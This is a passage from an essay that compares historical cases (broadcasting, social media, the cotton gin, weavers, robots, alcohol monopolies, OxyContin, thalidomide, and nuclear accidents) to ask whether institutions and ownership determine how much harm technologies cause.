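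In the United States, however, television was commercial from the start and seems to have done children no such harm. *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008) used differences in when American cities got television in the 1940s and 1950s to estimate its effect. Children who had television before starting school did very slightly better in tests as teenagers. The gains were larger for children from homes where English wasn't the main language or where the mother had little education.

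Commercial television thus did harm in egalitarian Norway and little or none in the more market-minded United States. What television replaced may explain this difference better than the kind of society does. An American child in 1952 whose parents spoke little English could learn the language from television. A Norwegian child in the 1980s already had a public channel with children's programmes, and the new channels mostly added light entertainment.

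### Public and commercial broadcasters

Many European countries gave television to public-service broadcasters, which are publicly funded and have a duty to inform. If selling attention is the problem, their audiences should be better off. *Media System, Public Knowledge and Democracy* (Curran, Iyengar and colleagues, 2009) compared Denmark and Finland, where public broadcasters dominated, with the United States, which relied on the market, and Britain, which had a mixture. The study analysed the news in each country and tested about a thousand people in each on what they knew.

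Public broadcasters gave more time to public affairs and foreign news, and their audiences knew more about both. About six in ten Americans, four in ten Britons and two in ten Danes and Finns could not identify the Kyoto accords as a treaty on climate change. The gap in knowledge between less educated people and the rest was also smaller in the Nordic countries.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of television. The four countries also differ in their schools, size, wealth and inequality, and Curran and colleagues could not compare the same countries before and after a change of television system. Danes may know more about the rest of the world because Denmark is small. Knowing little about a treaty also doesn't necessarily make people easier to manipulate.

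*Auntie Knows Best?* (Soroka, Andrew and colleagues, 2013) improved on this by matching otherwise similar viewers of public and commercial news within each country. People who watched public news generally knew more about current affairs. But matching can't account for curiosity, and curious people may prefer the public channel. The benefit also varied a good deal between countries, and seemed to depend on whether the broadcaster was legally independent, how much of its funding was public, and how many people watched it.

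The events in Germany in 1933 fit the view that a broadcaster's independence matters. More recently, Poland's public television became a mouthpiece for the Law and Justice party after it won the 2015 election, even though the broadcaster was not run for profit. Removing the commercial motive does not determine who will use the channel instead, and a broadcaster that depends on a minister may be worse than one that depends on advertisers.

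### Social media

Social media companies run much the same service in dozens of countries with very different institutions, which should make comparison easier. *A Systematic Review of Worldwide Causal and Correlational Evidence on Digital Media and Democracy* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2023) covers 496 studies. The apparent benefits, such as greater political participation and exposure to news, often appeared in autocracies and new democracies. Falling trust, growing populism and polarisation were more pronounced in established democracies.

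This should surprise anyone who expects good institutions to make a technology safe. But most of the studies show only correlation, and researchers tend to ask different questions in different countries. They may look for polarisation in Sweden and protest in Iran, for example. The same change can also be good in one country and bad in another. A fall in trust is probably a loss if the government is honest, but if it is corrupt, people may simply have learned that it is.

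*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) combines surveys of some 840,000 people in 116 countries with maps of where fast mobile internet had arrived. Mobile internet lowered approval of the government, but only where the government did not censor the internet. The effect was stronger where the government censored the traditional press. Mobile internet also made people more aware of actual corruption and, in Europe, increased the vote for populist parties. Autocrats who censor the internet therefore avoid a check on their power that it would otherwise provide.

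Experiments allow a closer comparison. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections. Those who left became slightly happier, knew less about the news, and moved a little closer together on political issues. Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the Effects of Facebook Usage in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*, ran a similar experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. People who left Facebook came to think worse of other ethnic groups, especially if they lived among few members of those groups. The researchers suggest that these people had been using Facebook for contact with other groups that they lacked offline.

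So leaving the same platform made Americans less divided and Bosnians more divided. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments differed in length, timing and the kind of division they measured. A much larger American experiment in 2020, in which about 35,000 people stayed off Facebook or Instagram for up to six weeks, found little or no effect on polarisation, so the American effect may never have been large. None of these experiments can show what would happen if everyone left at once, since the people who quit still lived among friends, politicians and journalists who hadn't.

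As with German radio, the internet's effect on hate crime depended on existing prejudice. In *Social Media and Xenophobia*, Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019) found that a Russian social network increased ethnic hate crimes mainly in cities where nationalist feeling was already strong. Danning cites a similar result for the United States, where broadband internet increased racial hate crimes only in areas with more racism. Germany, Russia and the United States had very different governments and media owners, but in all three the message did the most damage among people already receptive to it.

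The argument about consumer markets predicts more specifically that platforms will harm people by competing for their attention. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the posts Twitter's algorithm showed people with those they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm, which favoured posts people were likely to click on or answer, showed them more anger and more hostility to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose for them. This resembles what happened when developers trained chatbots on users' ratings, except that Twitter's users could tell something was wrong, and many stayed anyway.

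Such a feed is easy to change. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 Americans on X (formerly Twitter). After about ten days, people shown less hostile political content felt roughly two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people shown more felt cooler by a similar amount. The effect was small, but it came from reordering feeds on the same platform in the same country, without changing who owned X or how it made money.

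### Power, consumer markets and prejudice

The evidence best supports the claim about power. German radio is the strongest evidence that a technology can go from a mild protection to a danger when someone else takes control of it. The study of mobile internet also shows that rulers can keep its benefits from citizens by censoring it. Rwanda fits the claim too, since RTLM's promise of impunity depended on the government, but no one has compared it with a country where a similar station lacked government support. Coughlin persuaded people without state power, and the damage stayed limited, as the claim would predict. His weak position in 1936 could also explain this.

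The evidence also supports the claim about consumer markets, but less strongly. Competition for viewers harmed children in Italy and Norway, and Twitter's feed made people angrier than they wanted to be. These effects are mostly small, and early American television had no effect of this kind. The Norwegian case is evidence against blaming consumer society as a whole. Commercial television did harm there despite the country's equality and welfare state, so the business of selling attention seems to have been enough to cause it.

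The importance of old prejudices supports neither claim. Whether Nazi propaganda worked depended on a place's history, and similar patterns appeared in Russia and the United States, where different people held power and different companies ran the media. Society clearly matters here, but breaking up a monopoly or banning advertisements would not remove the prejudice. The effect of leaving Facebook disappeared in the large American experiment, which also supports neither claim and is a reason to be cautious about blaming a platform for divisions that existed before it.

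## Did institutions decide who was hurt by labour-saving machines?

A machine that does a job more cheaply may leave the people who used to do it with little to live on. If unequal power makes technology dangerous, the same machine should do more harm where workers can't vote, bargain or leave. Cotton provides two early tests of this, one on each side of the Atlantic, and industrial robots provide a recent test with much better data.

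### The cotton gin

Raw cotton is full of sticky seeds, which enslaved workers in the American South had to pull out by hand. One person could clean about a pound a day, according to Searchable Museum's *King Cotton*. In 1793 Eli Whitney invented the cotton gin, a machine that removed the seeds with rotating teeth and brushes. PBS's *Growth and Entrenchment of Slavery* quotes his claim that two people with a gin driven by horses or water could clean as much in a day as a hundred could by hand.

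The gin saved labour only in cleaning, and people still had to grow and pick the cotton. Suppose that growing and picking a pound took half a day and cleaning it by hand took another day. At the speed Whitney claimed, the gin cut cleaning to a fiftieth of a day, so the total fell from a day and a half to just over half a day. If planters had grown the same amount of cotton as before, they would have needed about a third as many workers. But the Bill of Rights Institute's *Eli Whitney and the Cotton Gin* says output rose thirtyfold, from 2 million pounds to more than 60 million by 1805. Under these assumptions, that much cotton took about ten times as much work as before, nearly all of it in the fields.

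According to Prologue Magazine, the census counted 697,624 enslaved people in 1790 and 1,191,362 in 1810. There were about four million by 1860. In 1850, more than half of all enslaved people were producing cotton. These numbers alone don't measure how much harm the cotton gin did, because the free population grew even faster, partly through immigration. Congress banned the import of enslaved people starting in 1808, so most of the later increase came from births, many of which would have happened without the gin.

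The price of enslaved people is better evidence. According to Macmillan's *Technology, Cotton, and Slaves*, it roughly doubled between 1795 and 1805 even as the number of enslaved people grew, so planters evidently wanted workers much more than before. If the workers had been free, competition among planters would probably have raised their wages. Under slavery, the planters paid other slaveholders instead, while the workers faced harsher, more regimented days and a greater risk that an owner would sell them away from their families.

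It is hard to say how much of this was due to the gin. British mills already wanted cotton when Whitney built the gin, and without them the South would have had far fewer buyers. Governments forced the Creek, Choctaw and other Native nations off much of the land that planters then used for cotton. Each cause increased the effects of the others, so it makes little sense to assign percentages of blame.

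The gin, the mills and the land explain why the South grew so much cotton, while slave law explains why growing it was so terrible for the people who did the work. Southern farmers still used gins after the Civil War, and by 1880 they were growing more cotton than before it. Most formerly enslaved people were still poor, and many faced violence, but nobody could sell their children any more.

The cotton gin also strengthened the law. Some of the country's founders may have expected slavery to die out because it didn't pay, according to the National Constitution Center's *The cotton gin*. By making slavery profitable, the gin gave slaveholders a much stronger reason to defend it. Keeping the gin from them would hardly have been possible, since pirated versions were in use before Whitney had his patent.

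### Britain's handloom weavers

Cotton machinery at first made British weavers better off. In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton into yarn, and by about 1795 it took 300. Cheaper yarn increased demand for weavers. In the trade's best years, from about 1780 to 1800, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for four days' work. Weaving was easy to learn and people could do it at home, so thousands took it up, including spinners who had lost their work to machines.

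*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, by the economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), describes what happened next. It gives wages in old pence (240 to the pound).

| Year | Handloom weavers | Their weekly wage | Factory weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 pence | few |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 pence | 11,000 |
| 1830–31 | 240,000 | 75 pence | 56,000 |

A parliamentary committee calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly income could buy. The average fell from 281 pounds of food around 1800 to 103 pounds around 1820. By then, cotton factory workers earned 124 pence a week, about a quarter more than handloom weavers, but factory jobs were scarce and many weavers hated the idea of working to an employer's timetable.

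Acemoglu and Johnson blame the fall in handloom weavers' wages on the power loom, which let factories weave by machine. That explanation fits the years after 1820 much better than the years before. In 1820 there were only 14,150 power looms, and early ones were hardly faster than handlooms. The rate for weaving muslin in Bolton had also been falling since about 1800, when there was almost no factory weaving. Between 1806 and 1820 the number of handloom weavers rose by 56,000, so part of the early fall in wages probably came from too many people entering an easy trade. Power looms, which numbered at least 100,000 by 1833, then made recovery impossible.

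British institutions did little to help the weavers. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832. The law prevented workers from bargaining together, but nobody enforced it against factory owners, who agreed not to hire anyone who had left another mill in the area. In August 1819 about 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, and the authorities broke up the meeting by force. It is unclear whether votes or unions could have saved handloom weaving. A legal minimum rate would have given weavers more for each piece of cloth, but also given merchants a reason to turn to power looms sooner. A government that answered to the weavers could still have supported them while they looked for other work.

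### Why did British wages eventually rise?

The economic historian Robert Allen argued that it took a long time for workers in general to gain much, even though cheap cloth might have been expected to benefit those who weren't weavers. In his account, output per worker grew for decades while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) stagnated. He called this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s.

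Other historians are more optimistic. Estimates of how much real wages rose between 1770 and 1833 range from 8 per cent to 40 per cent, depending on which wages and prices historians use. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's price index, while Gregory Clark's shows a larger rise in real wages. Even 40 per cent over 63 years is only about half a per cent a year. Most historians agree that real wages grew steadily from the middle or late 1830s, although city life remained dangerously unhealthy until at least the 1850s.

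David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, changed his mind about whether machines reduced the demand for labour. In 1819 he told Parliament that they did not. Two years later he added a chapter to his main work admitting that they could, and wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work, "there would be no demand for labor."

Acemoglu and Johnson explain how productivity can rise without raising wages. Suppose ten weavers make 100 yards of cloth a day, and a mill then installs machines with which two minders make 200. Output per worker has risen from 10 yards to 100. But if a third minder would add nothing, the owner has no reason to compete for one, so wages needn't rise. For workers to gain, the new technology must also create jobs in which an extra person is useful, such as designing, repairing and keeping accounts. Acemoglu and Johnson think such jobs became widespread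 only after about 1850, with railways and heavy industry.

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that better technology wouldn't have been enough by itself to help workers, who also needed the power to claim a share of the gains. They credit wider voting rights and stronger unions for much of the improvement after 1850.

Allen's explanation doesn't require any change in politics. Machines raised profits, owners saved and invested much of the money, and capital per worker eventually grew enough for wages to rise along with output. Ricardo may have expected something similar. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, the historian Joel Mokyr and his colleagues interpret Ricardo's new chapter to mean that higher productivity would eventually lead to more saving and more demand for labour.

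The timing favours Allen's explanation of how wages began to rise. They were growing steadily by the late 1830s, but most working men in the towns couldn't vote until 1867, and unions had no secure legal status until 1871. Votes and unions may well have increased workers' share later. But by then Britain also had more capital and more useful jobs for people, so we can't tell from its history alone how much each contributed.

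The American South shows that demand for labour isn't always enough to make workers better off. Demand rose enormously there, but the enslaved workers gained nothing from it because they couldn't leave. British workers were poor and had no vote, but most of them could change employers. Cotton is therefore strong evidence that workers need some power to benefit from a machine, but much weaker evidence that they need votes and unions.

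### Robots in the United States and Germany

Industrial robots allow a closer comparison, because economists have used nearly the same method to study them in two rich democracies with different labour institutions. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) covers the United States from 1990 to 2007. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) covers 402 German localities from 1994 to 2014 and uses social security records to follow individual workers.

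Nobody has counted the robots in each town over these years, so both teams estimated them from national figures for each industry. If carmakers install 100 robots for every thousand workers, and a tenth of a town's workers make cars, the estimate for the town is 10 robots per thousand workers. An industry might automate because it is in trouble at home, which would make robots look more harmful than they are. To reduce this problem, the teams relied on how quickly the same industries had adopted robots in other rich countries.

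| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Total local jobs, for each extra robot | about 6 fewer | no clear change |
| Service jobs | fewer in retail and personal services | about 2 more for each robot |
| Average local wages | lower | no clear change |

In the United States, one more robot per thousand workers reduced local wages by 0.77 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that each robot eliminated about 3.3 jobs nationally, fewer than it did locally, because other places benefited from cheaper goods. The areas that later got the most robots had not been doing noticeably worse between 1970 and 1990, so it is less likely that they were already in decline.

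Germany had far more robots for its size, and each new one reduced manufacturing employment by about 1.7 jobs, but jobs in services made up for the loss. Many factory workers also moved to better jobs in the same plant, and robots made them more likely to stay with their employer. Those who had to leave usually earned less afterwards. The largest part of the fall in manufacturing employment came from young people who never got a factory job. They tended to find work in services, and more of them went to university, so it isn't clear that they lost out.

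### Unions or cars?

A column on the German findings, published by the Japanese research institute RIETI, attributes much of workers' greater job security to unions and works councils. A works council is a group of elected employees with a legal say in how a plant treats its workers. It can veto a dismissal, for example, unless a labour court overrules it.

Dauth and colleagues compared German regions with higher and lower union membership. Where membership was below the median, robots eliminated about three times as many manufacturing jobs as in the other regions, and workers were less likely to stay in their original plant. But the estimates are so imprecise that chance could explain the difference in job losses. Dauth and colleagues also acknowledge that the regions may differ in other ways.

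Unions also don't obviously explain the new service jobs, without which Germany would have lost employment overall. Most of these jobs were in services that companies buy from each other, such as IT, cleaning and security, and the growth came mainly from places where carmakers had installed robots. Germany exports many cars, and if robots let a carmaker sell more of them abroad, it can spend more on local services even while it employs fewer people on the assembly line. Industry mix therefore explains better than unions why total employment held up in Germany. It doesn't explain everything, because manufacturing job losses were similar outside the car industry.

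*Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) controls for industry mix by comparing workers within Germany. The researchers matched each production worker in plants that got their first robots between 2015 and 2018 with a similar worker in a plant without robots, in the same industry and type of occupation. They did this separately for plants with and without works councils, which gave them about 17,700 workers in 718 plants.

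Robots made workers about 4 percentage points more likely to stay in their plant, but only if it had a works council. In plants without one, workers were about 1 point less likely to have a job anywhere three years later. Councils particularly helped workers over 55, who find it harder to get another job. Plants with councils also trained more of their workers when the robots arrived, bought better robots, and had faster productivity growth afterwards. These results suggest that protecting workers doesn't require giving up the benefits of a new machine.

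The councils improved retention only where workers were easy to replace, because employers had their own reasons to keep people when labour was scarce. But employees decide whether to set up a council, so plants with one may also be better managed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

Strong unions don't help everyone. *Robots and unions*, by Parolin and colleagues, compares 27 European countries and the United States from 1998 to 2019. As robots spread, industrial jobs for young and less educated workers fell more in countries with higher union membership, while unemployment fell more in countries with lower membership. Huetsch also finds that young workers lose more jobs and wages relative to older ones where more of the workers exposed to automation belong to unions. One explanation is that employers who can't easily dismiss workers hire fewer new ones. In the German regions, by contrast,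 fewer young people went into manufacturing where unions were weak, but that estimate is also imprecise.

Labour institutions therefore seem to influence who is hurt by robots more clearly than they influence how many jobs disappear in total. The power they give workers doesn't always favour the weakest. A works council answers to the people who already work in the plant, and a school-leaver looking for a job there has no vote in it.

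Much less research compares AI's effects on workers under different labour institutions. Acemoglu and Johnson fear that employers will use AI to replace some workers and monitor the rest more closely. German works councils have legal rights over both dismissals and workplace monitoring. If AI made workers easier to replace, employers would have fewer reasons of their own to keep them, and such rights would matter more.

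But automation can also weaken the institutions that protect workers. In *Unions and robots*, Balcázar (2022) found that robots reduced union membership in the United States between 2004 and 2014 and, with it, labour's political influence. He suggests that robots made the remaining skilled workers more productive, so they had less to gain from union activity. If AI has the same effect, or makes workers unnecessary altogether, unions may be much weaker by the time a country needs them to share out the gains.

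## Did rules and ownership change the harm done by dangerous products and plants?

A German works council protects people in one plant without changing who owns it. If institutions this narrow can prevent most of the harm a technology does, a society can make the technology safe without restructuring itself. Alcohol, medicines and nuclear power are good tests of this because governments have treated similar products very differently and death counts are usually available.

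### Selling alcohol without private profit

In 1850, the Swedish town of Falun began limiting private profit from the sale of spirits. The system took its name from Gothenburg, which developed it further in 1865. A town gave its trade in spirits to a single company, which could keep only ordinary interest on the money invested in it. The rest of the profit went to useful local causes. According to *Sweden. Its People and its Industry*, an early handbook on the country, bar managers earned a commission on food and soft drinks but none on spirits, so they gained nothing by selling more spirits. Companies often left some of their licences unused, which a business run for profit would rarely do.

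The system still left beer to private sellers, and a town that paid for a park with money from the spirits trade had a reason to want that trade to continue. The unused licences are evidence of how the companies behaved but not of how much people drank, since anyone who found the spirits bar closed could buy beer.

Later changes to Nordic alcohol laws provide better evidence on drinking. Finland had a state alcohol monopoly too, and loosened it abruptly at the start of 1969. Grocers could now sell medium-strength beer, more restaurants opened, and the monopoly opened shops in the countryside for the first time. Alcohol consumption per person rose by nearly 50 per cent.

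Makela (2002), in *Whose Drinking Does the Liberalization of Alcohol Policy Increase?*, used a survey of 1,720 Finns, carried out in 1968 and repeated in 1969, to find out whose drinking rose with the reform. People who drink unusually heavily in one year tend to drink less in the next even if the law stays the same, so simply comparing the two years would have been misleading. Makela estimated the size of this effect from surveys in Norway and the United States, where the Finnish reform did not apply, and allowed for it. Every group drank more, and those who already drank the most increased their drinking the most.

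Rising incomes can hardly explain such a large and sudden increase. But the law changed several things at once, and some of the new shops belonged to the state. The Finnish reform is therefore good evidence that people drink more when alcohol is easier to get, but much weaker evidence that private profit caused the increase.

Sweden still has a state monopoly, Systembolaget, which sells nearly all takeaway alcohol stronger than 3.5 per cent. It has no profit motive and reports to the health ministry. In *Estimating the public health impact of disbanding a government alcohol monopoly*, Stockwell, Sherk and colleagues (2018) estimated what would happen if Sweden abolished it. In one scenario, three times as many private liquor shops replaced Systembolaget's 436 shops. In the other, all 6,900 Swedish grocery shops sold alcohol.

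The researchers estimated how each scenario would change prices, opening hours and advertising, partly from experience in Canada and the United States. They then used earlier studies to estimate how much each change would affect sales.

| Change | Effect with private liquor shops | Effect with grocery shops |
|---|---|---|
| More shops | +9.5 per cent | +16.4 per cent |
| Longer hours and Sunday opening | +4.8 per cent | +6.0 per cent |
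| Higher average prices | −2.8 per cent | −1.4 per cent |
| Lower prices for the cheapest drinks | +13.3 per cent | +16.7 per cent |
| More advertising and promotion | +2.5 per cent | +5.0 per cent |
| Total drinking, from all sources | +20.0 per cent | +31.2 per cent |

The total is smaller than the sum of the other rows because people would buy less alcohol abroad and from other sources that official sales figures leave out.

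Stockwell and colleagues calculate that private liquor shops would cause 763 more deaths a year and grocery sales 1,234 more. They describe these as increases of 47 and 76 per cent over a baseline of 1,629 deaths. That baseline is lower because it subtracts about 450 deaths from heart disease and strokes that moderate drinking supposedly prevents, a benefit many researchers now doubt. Without the subtraction, the baseline is 2,081 deaths a year, and 763 more is an increase of 37 per cent. A second method, based on Swedish records of drinking and deaths since 1987, gave similar estimates of 850 and 1,418 extra deaths, although it covered only cirrhosis, injuries and suicide.

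Advertising, the part of selling closest to manipulation, accounts for only about a tenth of the predicted increase in sales. Most of the increase comes from cheap drinks and extra shops. So a government could, in principle, let private companies sell alcohol and still prevent much of the harm by setting a minimum price and limiting the number of shops. Stockwell and colleagues doubt that governments would do this, because private sellers are effective lobbyists. In Scotland, legal challenges led by the alcohol industry delayed a minimum price by six years, whereas a state monopoly can change its prices almost immediately.

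Forecasts of this kind can be badly wrong. In 2018 Finland allowed grocers to sell stronger drinks, and forecasters expected cider and ready-mixed drinks to become 40 per cent cheaper. According to *Finland*, an article by the temperance organisation Movendi International, prices fell much less, and drinking rose so little in the first year that the change could have been due to chance. If the cheapest drinks in Sweden didn't get cheaper, private liquor shops would increase sales by only about half as much as predicted.

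Later figures from Finland looked worse. Movendi International's *When liberalization is visible in injury statistics* reports an official evaluation that found about 160 more deaths a year from alcohol-related diseases and poisoning in 2019 and 2020 than in 2017. But the evaluation's figure only compares the years before and after the reform, and 2020 was also the first year of the pandemic.

The Nordic evidence makes it likely that a state monopoly reduces drinking, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from removing private profit and how much from having few shops with short hours. Sweden imposed these controls on one trade, alcohol, and remained a rich market economy.

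### OxyContin and the triplicate form

An even smaller change may have saved many lives in the United States. In January 1996 Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a painkiller containing a large dose of oxycodone, which is similar to morphine. The pill released the drug over twelve hours, but anyone who crushed it could get the whole dose at once. Purdue's sales representatives encouraged family doctors to prescribe OxyContin for long-term pain unrelated to cancer, and falsely claimed that it carried a low risk of abuse. Annual sales rose from $48 million in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 2000.

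When OxyContin arrived, five states (California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas) required doctors to prescribe drugs like it on a special form with three copies. The doctor kept one copy, and the pharmacy kept another and sent the third to a state agency that looked for suspicious prescribing. Doctors disliked the extra work and the thought of the government questioning their decisions. In 2001 only 58 per cent of Californian doctors had ordered the forms.

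For *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (2021), Alpert, Evans and colleagues obtained internal Purdue documents that had come to light through lawsuits and state investigations. Before OxyContin's launch, Purdue's market researchers found that doctors in states with triplicate forms were unlikely to prescribe it. The researchers recommended that "the product should only be positioned to physicians in non-triplicate states."

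Alpert and colleagues used this difference to estimate how many deaths OxyContin caused. Before 1996 the five states had more overdose deaths per person than the rest of the country, but the two rates followed similar trends. By 2000 the other states received more than two and a half times as much OxyContin per person, and their death rate soon overtook that of the five states. The table shows the estimated effect on states without the forms.

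| Years | Extra overdose deaths a year per 100,000 people | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31 per cent |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68 per cent |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76 per cent |

Alpert and colleagues estimate that the other states would have had 34 per cent fewer overdose deaths over the whole period if they had required triplicate forms when OxyContin arrived. The gap kept widening after 2010, when Purdue replaced the pill with a version harder to abuse. Many people who had misused the old pill switched to heroin, and dealers later mixed heroin with fentanyl, which is much stronger.

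The forms may have saved lives by making doctors cautious or by keeping Purdue's salespeople away. Indiana and Michigan help distinguish these explanations because they had required triplicate forms but stopped in 1994. Their doctors still prescribed about as little oxycodone in 1995 as doctors in the five states. But once Purdue launched OxyContin, overdose deaths in Indiana and Michigan rose almost exactly as they did in states that had never had the forms. The five states had all abolished the forms by 2004, but their overdose deaths still grew much more slowly afterwards.

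Alpert and colleagues conclude that marketing mattered more than any lasting habit of caution. Purdue concentrated its sales visits on doctors who already prescribed the most opioids (drugs like oxycodone and morphine), so states it had neglected in 1996 continued to get less attention. But two states are a small sample, and the researchers had no state-by-state figures for Purdue's early spending. The earliest payments to doctors they could compare were from 2013. From 2013 to 2016, Purdue paid 44 to 71 per cent more per person in states that had not had the forms.

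Four of the five states are among the largest in the country, and size itself might have affected their death rates. But comparing them with the next four largest states made the estimated effect bigger. If economic despair had caused the difference, suicides and deaths from alcoholic liver disease should have followed the same pattern, and they didn't. Sales of hydrocodone, a similar painkiller that the forms did not cover at the time, were almost identical in the two groups of states.

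The study does not measure how many people went without a painkiller they needed because their doctor wouldn't fill in the form. Leaving out this harm makes the forms look better than they should. Still, the estimated number of lives at stake is very large for such a minor rule. Purdue had the same profit motive in Texas as in Ohio, but trying to persuade Texan doctors was less likely to be profitable.

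### Thalidomide

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, approved OxyContin with a label suggesting that the drug's slow release would reduce abuse. It had been much more skeptical of thalidomide thirty-five years earlier.

The West German company Grünenthal first sold thalidomide as a flu remedy in November 1956, according to The Conversation's *Remind me again, what is thalidomide*. In 1957 it began selling the drug as a sedative, Contergan, and many pregnant women took it for anxiety or morning sickness. According to an Associated Press timeline (2012), a gynaecologist first warned Grünenthal in 1959 that the drug caused deformities in babies. The company kept selling it until 1961, by which time doctors in several countries had noticed a sharp rise in babies born with missing or shortened limbs.

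Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, including more than 5,000 in West Germany. In Britain, where it went on sale in 1958, it affected about 2,000 babies, around half of whom died within months, according to the encyclopaedia article *Thalidomide scandal*.

In the United States, by contrast, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. When an American company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, Frances Kelsey, a doctor at the FDA, thought the evidence was inadequate and repeatedly asked for more. The company gave samples to doctors while it waited, and at least 17 American children were born with deformities. The United States had more than three times as many people as West Germany, so at the West German rate about 16,000 American children would have been affected.

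Luck played a part in this. Kelsey first objected to gaps in the data and then learned that the drug could damage adults' nerves. Neither concern was about pregnancy. If the application had been more convincing, or a less persistent official had handled it, the FDA might have approved thalidomide before anyone knew what it did to babies.

But a persistent official also needs the power to block a drug's sale. Nobody in West Germany or Britain had to approve a new drug's safety before a company sold it, so someone like Kelsey could have raised the same objections there without keeping thalidomide off the market. Britain set up its Committee on the Safety of Drugs because of the disaster, according to *The History of Thalidomide* (2002). West Germany began requiring more extensive safety checks in 1978, according to *Contergan*, a page by the German bioethics centre DRZE. The page also says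 that animal experiments before the launch had shown no sign of side effects. A law that required only the usual tests of the 1950s might have let thalidomide through.

East Germany reportedly rejected thalidomide too, on the advice of a committee of experts. This is weak evidence that a country without private drug companies protects its people better, because East Germany may also have been reluctant to spend scarce foreign currency on a Western sedative, and the United States, which had private drug companies, also kept the drug out.

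East Germany's later record is less reassuring. Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a German campaign group, reports that in the 1980s East German officials, desperately short of medicines, let Western companies test drugs on patients there for an average of several thousand marks each. Stricter West German rules after thalidomide had made trials slower and volunteers harder to find. The rules made West Germans safer, but they also gave companies a reason to move some of the risk to a dictatorship, where patients had little chance to object.

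### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

The Soviet Union had no private power companies competing for customers, yet it had a much worse nuclear accident than the United States. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and reduced the emergency water supply, and about half the reactor core melted. A concrete containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside, and most studies have found no clear effect on the health of people nearby.

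On 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. By August, 31 people had died, another 203 had acute radiation sickness, and the authorities had evacuated 135,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. The number of evacuees eventually reached about 350,000. *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, published by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, cites a United Nations committee that attributed about 5,000 thyroid cancers to the accident but found no evidence of any other major public health effect from radiation after twenty years. Other estimates of the eventual death toll run into the thousands, but those deaths would be almost impossible to detect among the much larger number of cancer deaths from other causes.

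One reason for the difference was reactor design. A reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which particles called neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons. At Three Mile Island, the cooling water also kept the reaction going, so losing water slowed the reaction. At Chernobyl, blocks of graphite kept the reaction going, and the water absorbed some of the neutrons. When the water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons, and under some conditions the reactor's power rose. This produced more steam, which raised the power further.

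The operators planned to run the test at 700 megawatts of heat. The power fell to 30 megawatts, and they could raise it only to 200, but they went ahead with the test. By then they had pulled out nearly all the control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. During the test, four of the eight cooling pumps slowed, more water turned to steam, and the power rose.

The emergency shutdown at Chernobyl probably worsened the accident. Most of the control rods had graphite hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons. As the rods came down from their highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly sped up the reaction there. The rods also took 18 seconds to go in fully. The chamber around the core could withstand the steam from about two burst fuel channels. More than that burst, and the pressure lifted the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover.

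Soviet experts told a conference in Vienna that August that the operators had caused the disaster by breaking the rules. They admitted that steam could speed up the reaction, but did not mention the flaw in the rods. The safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at first found this explanation plausible, but revised that judgement in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7. Some of the rules that the operators had supposedly broken did not exist. For example, no rule prohibited them from running the reactor below 700 megawatts for long periods, though the advisers thought one should have.

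Engineers had discovered the flaw in the rods in 1983 at another Soviet plant, in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants about it and said he would change the design, but he didn't. Chernobyl's operators didn't know what had happened, or why, in a 1975 accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad. The IAEA's advisers still blamed the operators for changing the test on the spot, but gave much more weight than before to the reactor's design and to the organisations responsible for it.

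Soviet officials approved the design even though it failed to meet many of the country's own safety standards. The regulator was neither independent nor strong enough to resist pressure to meet production goals. Writers on AI attribute very similar pressure to markets, but here it came from government plans.

American institutions had also failed to pass on a warning. In 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also reduced the emergency water supply, but nobody made sure the operators at Three Mile Island learned from this. The two countries differed more in how they limited the damage and what they did afterwards. Within seven months of the Three Mile Island accident, an American commission published a report that criticised the regulator as well as the company. The IAEA says that far-reaching changes followed in the United States, but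 that the Soviet Union hadn't acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island by the time of Chernobyl.

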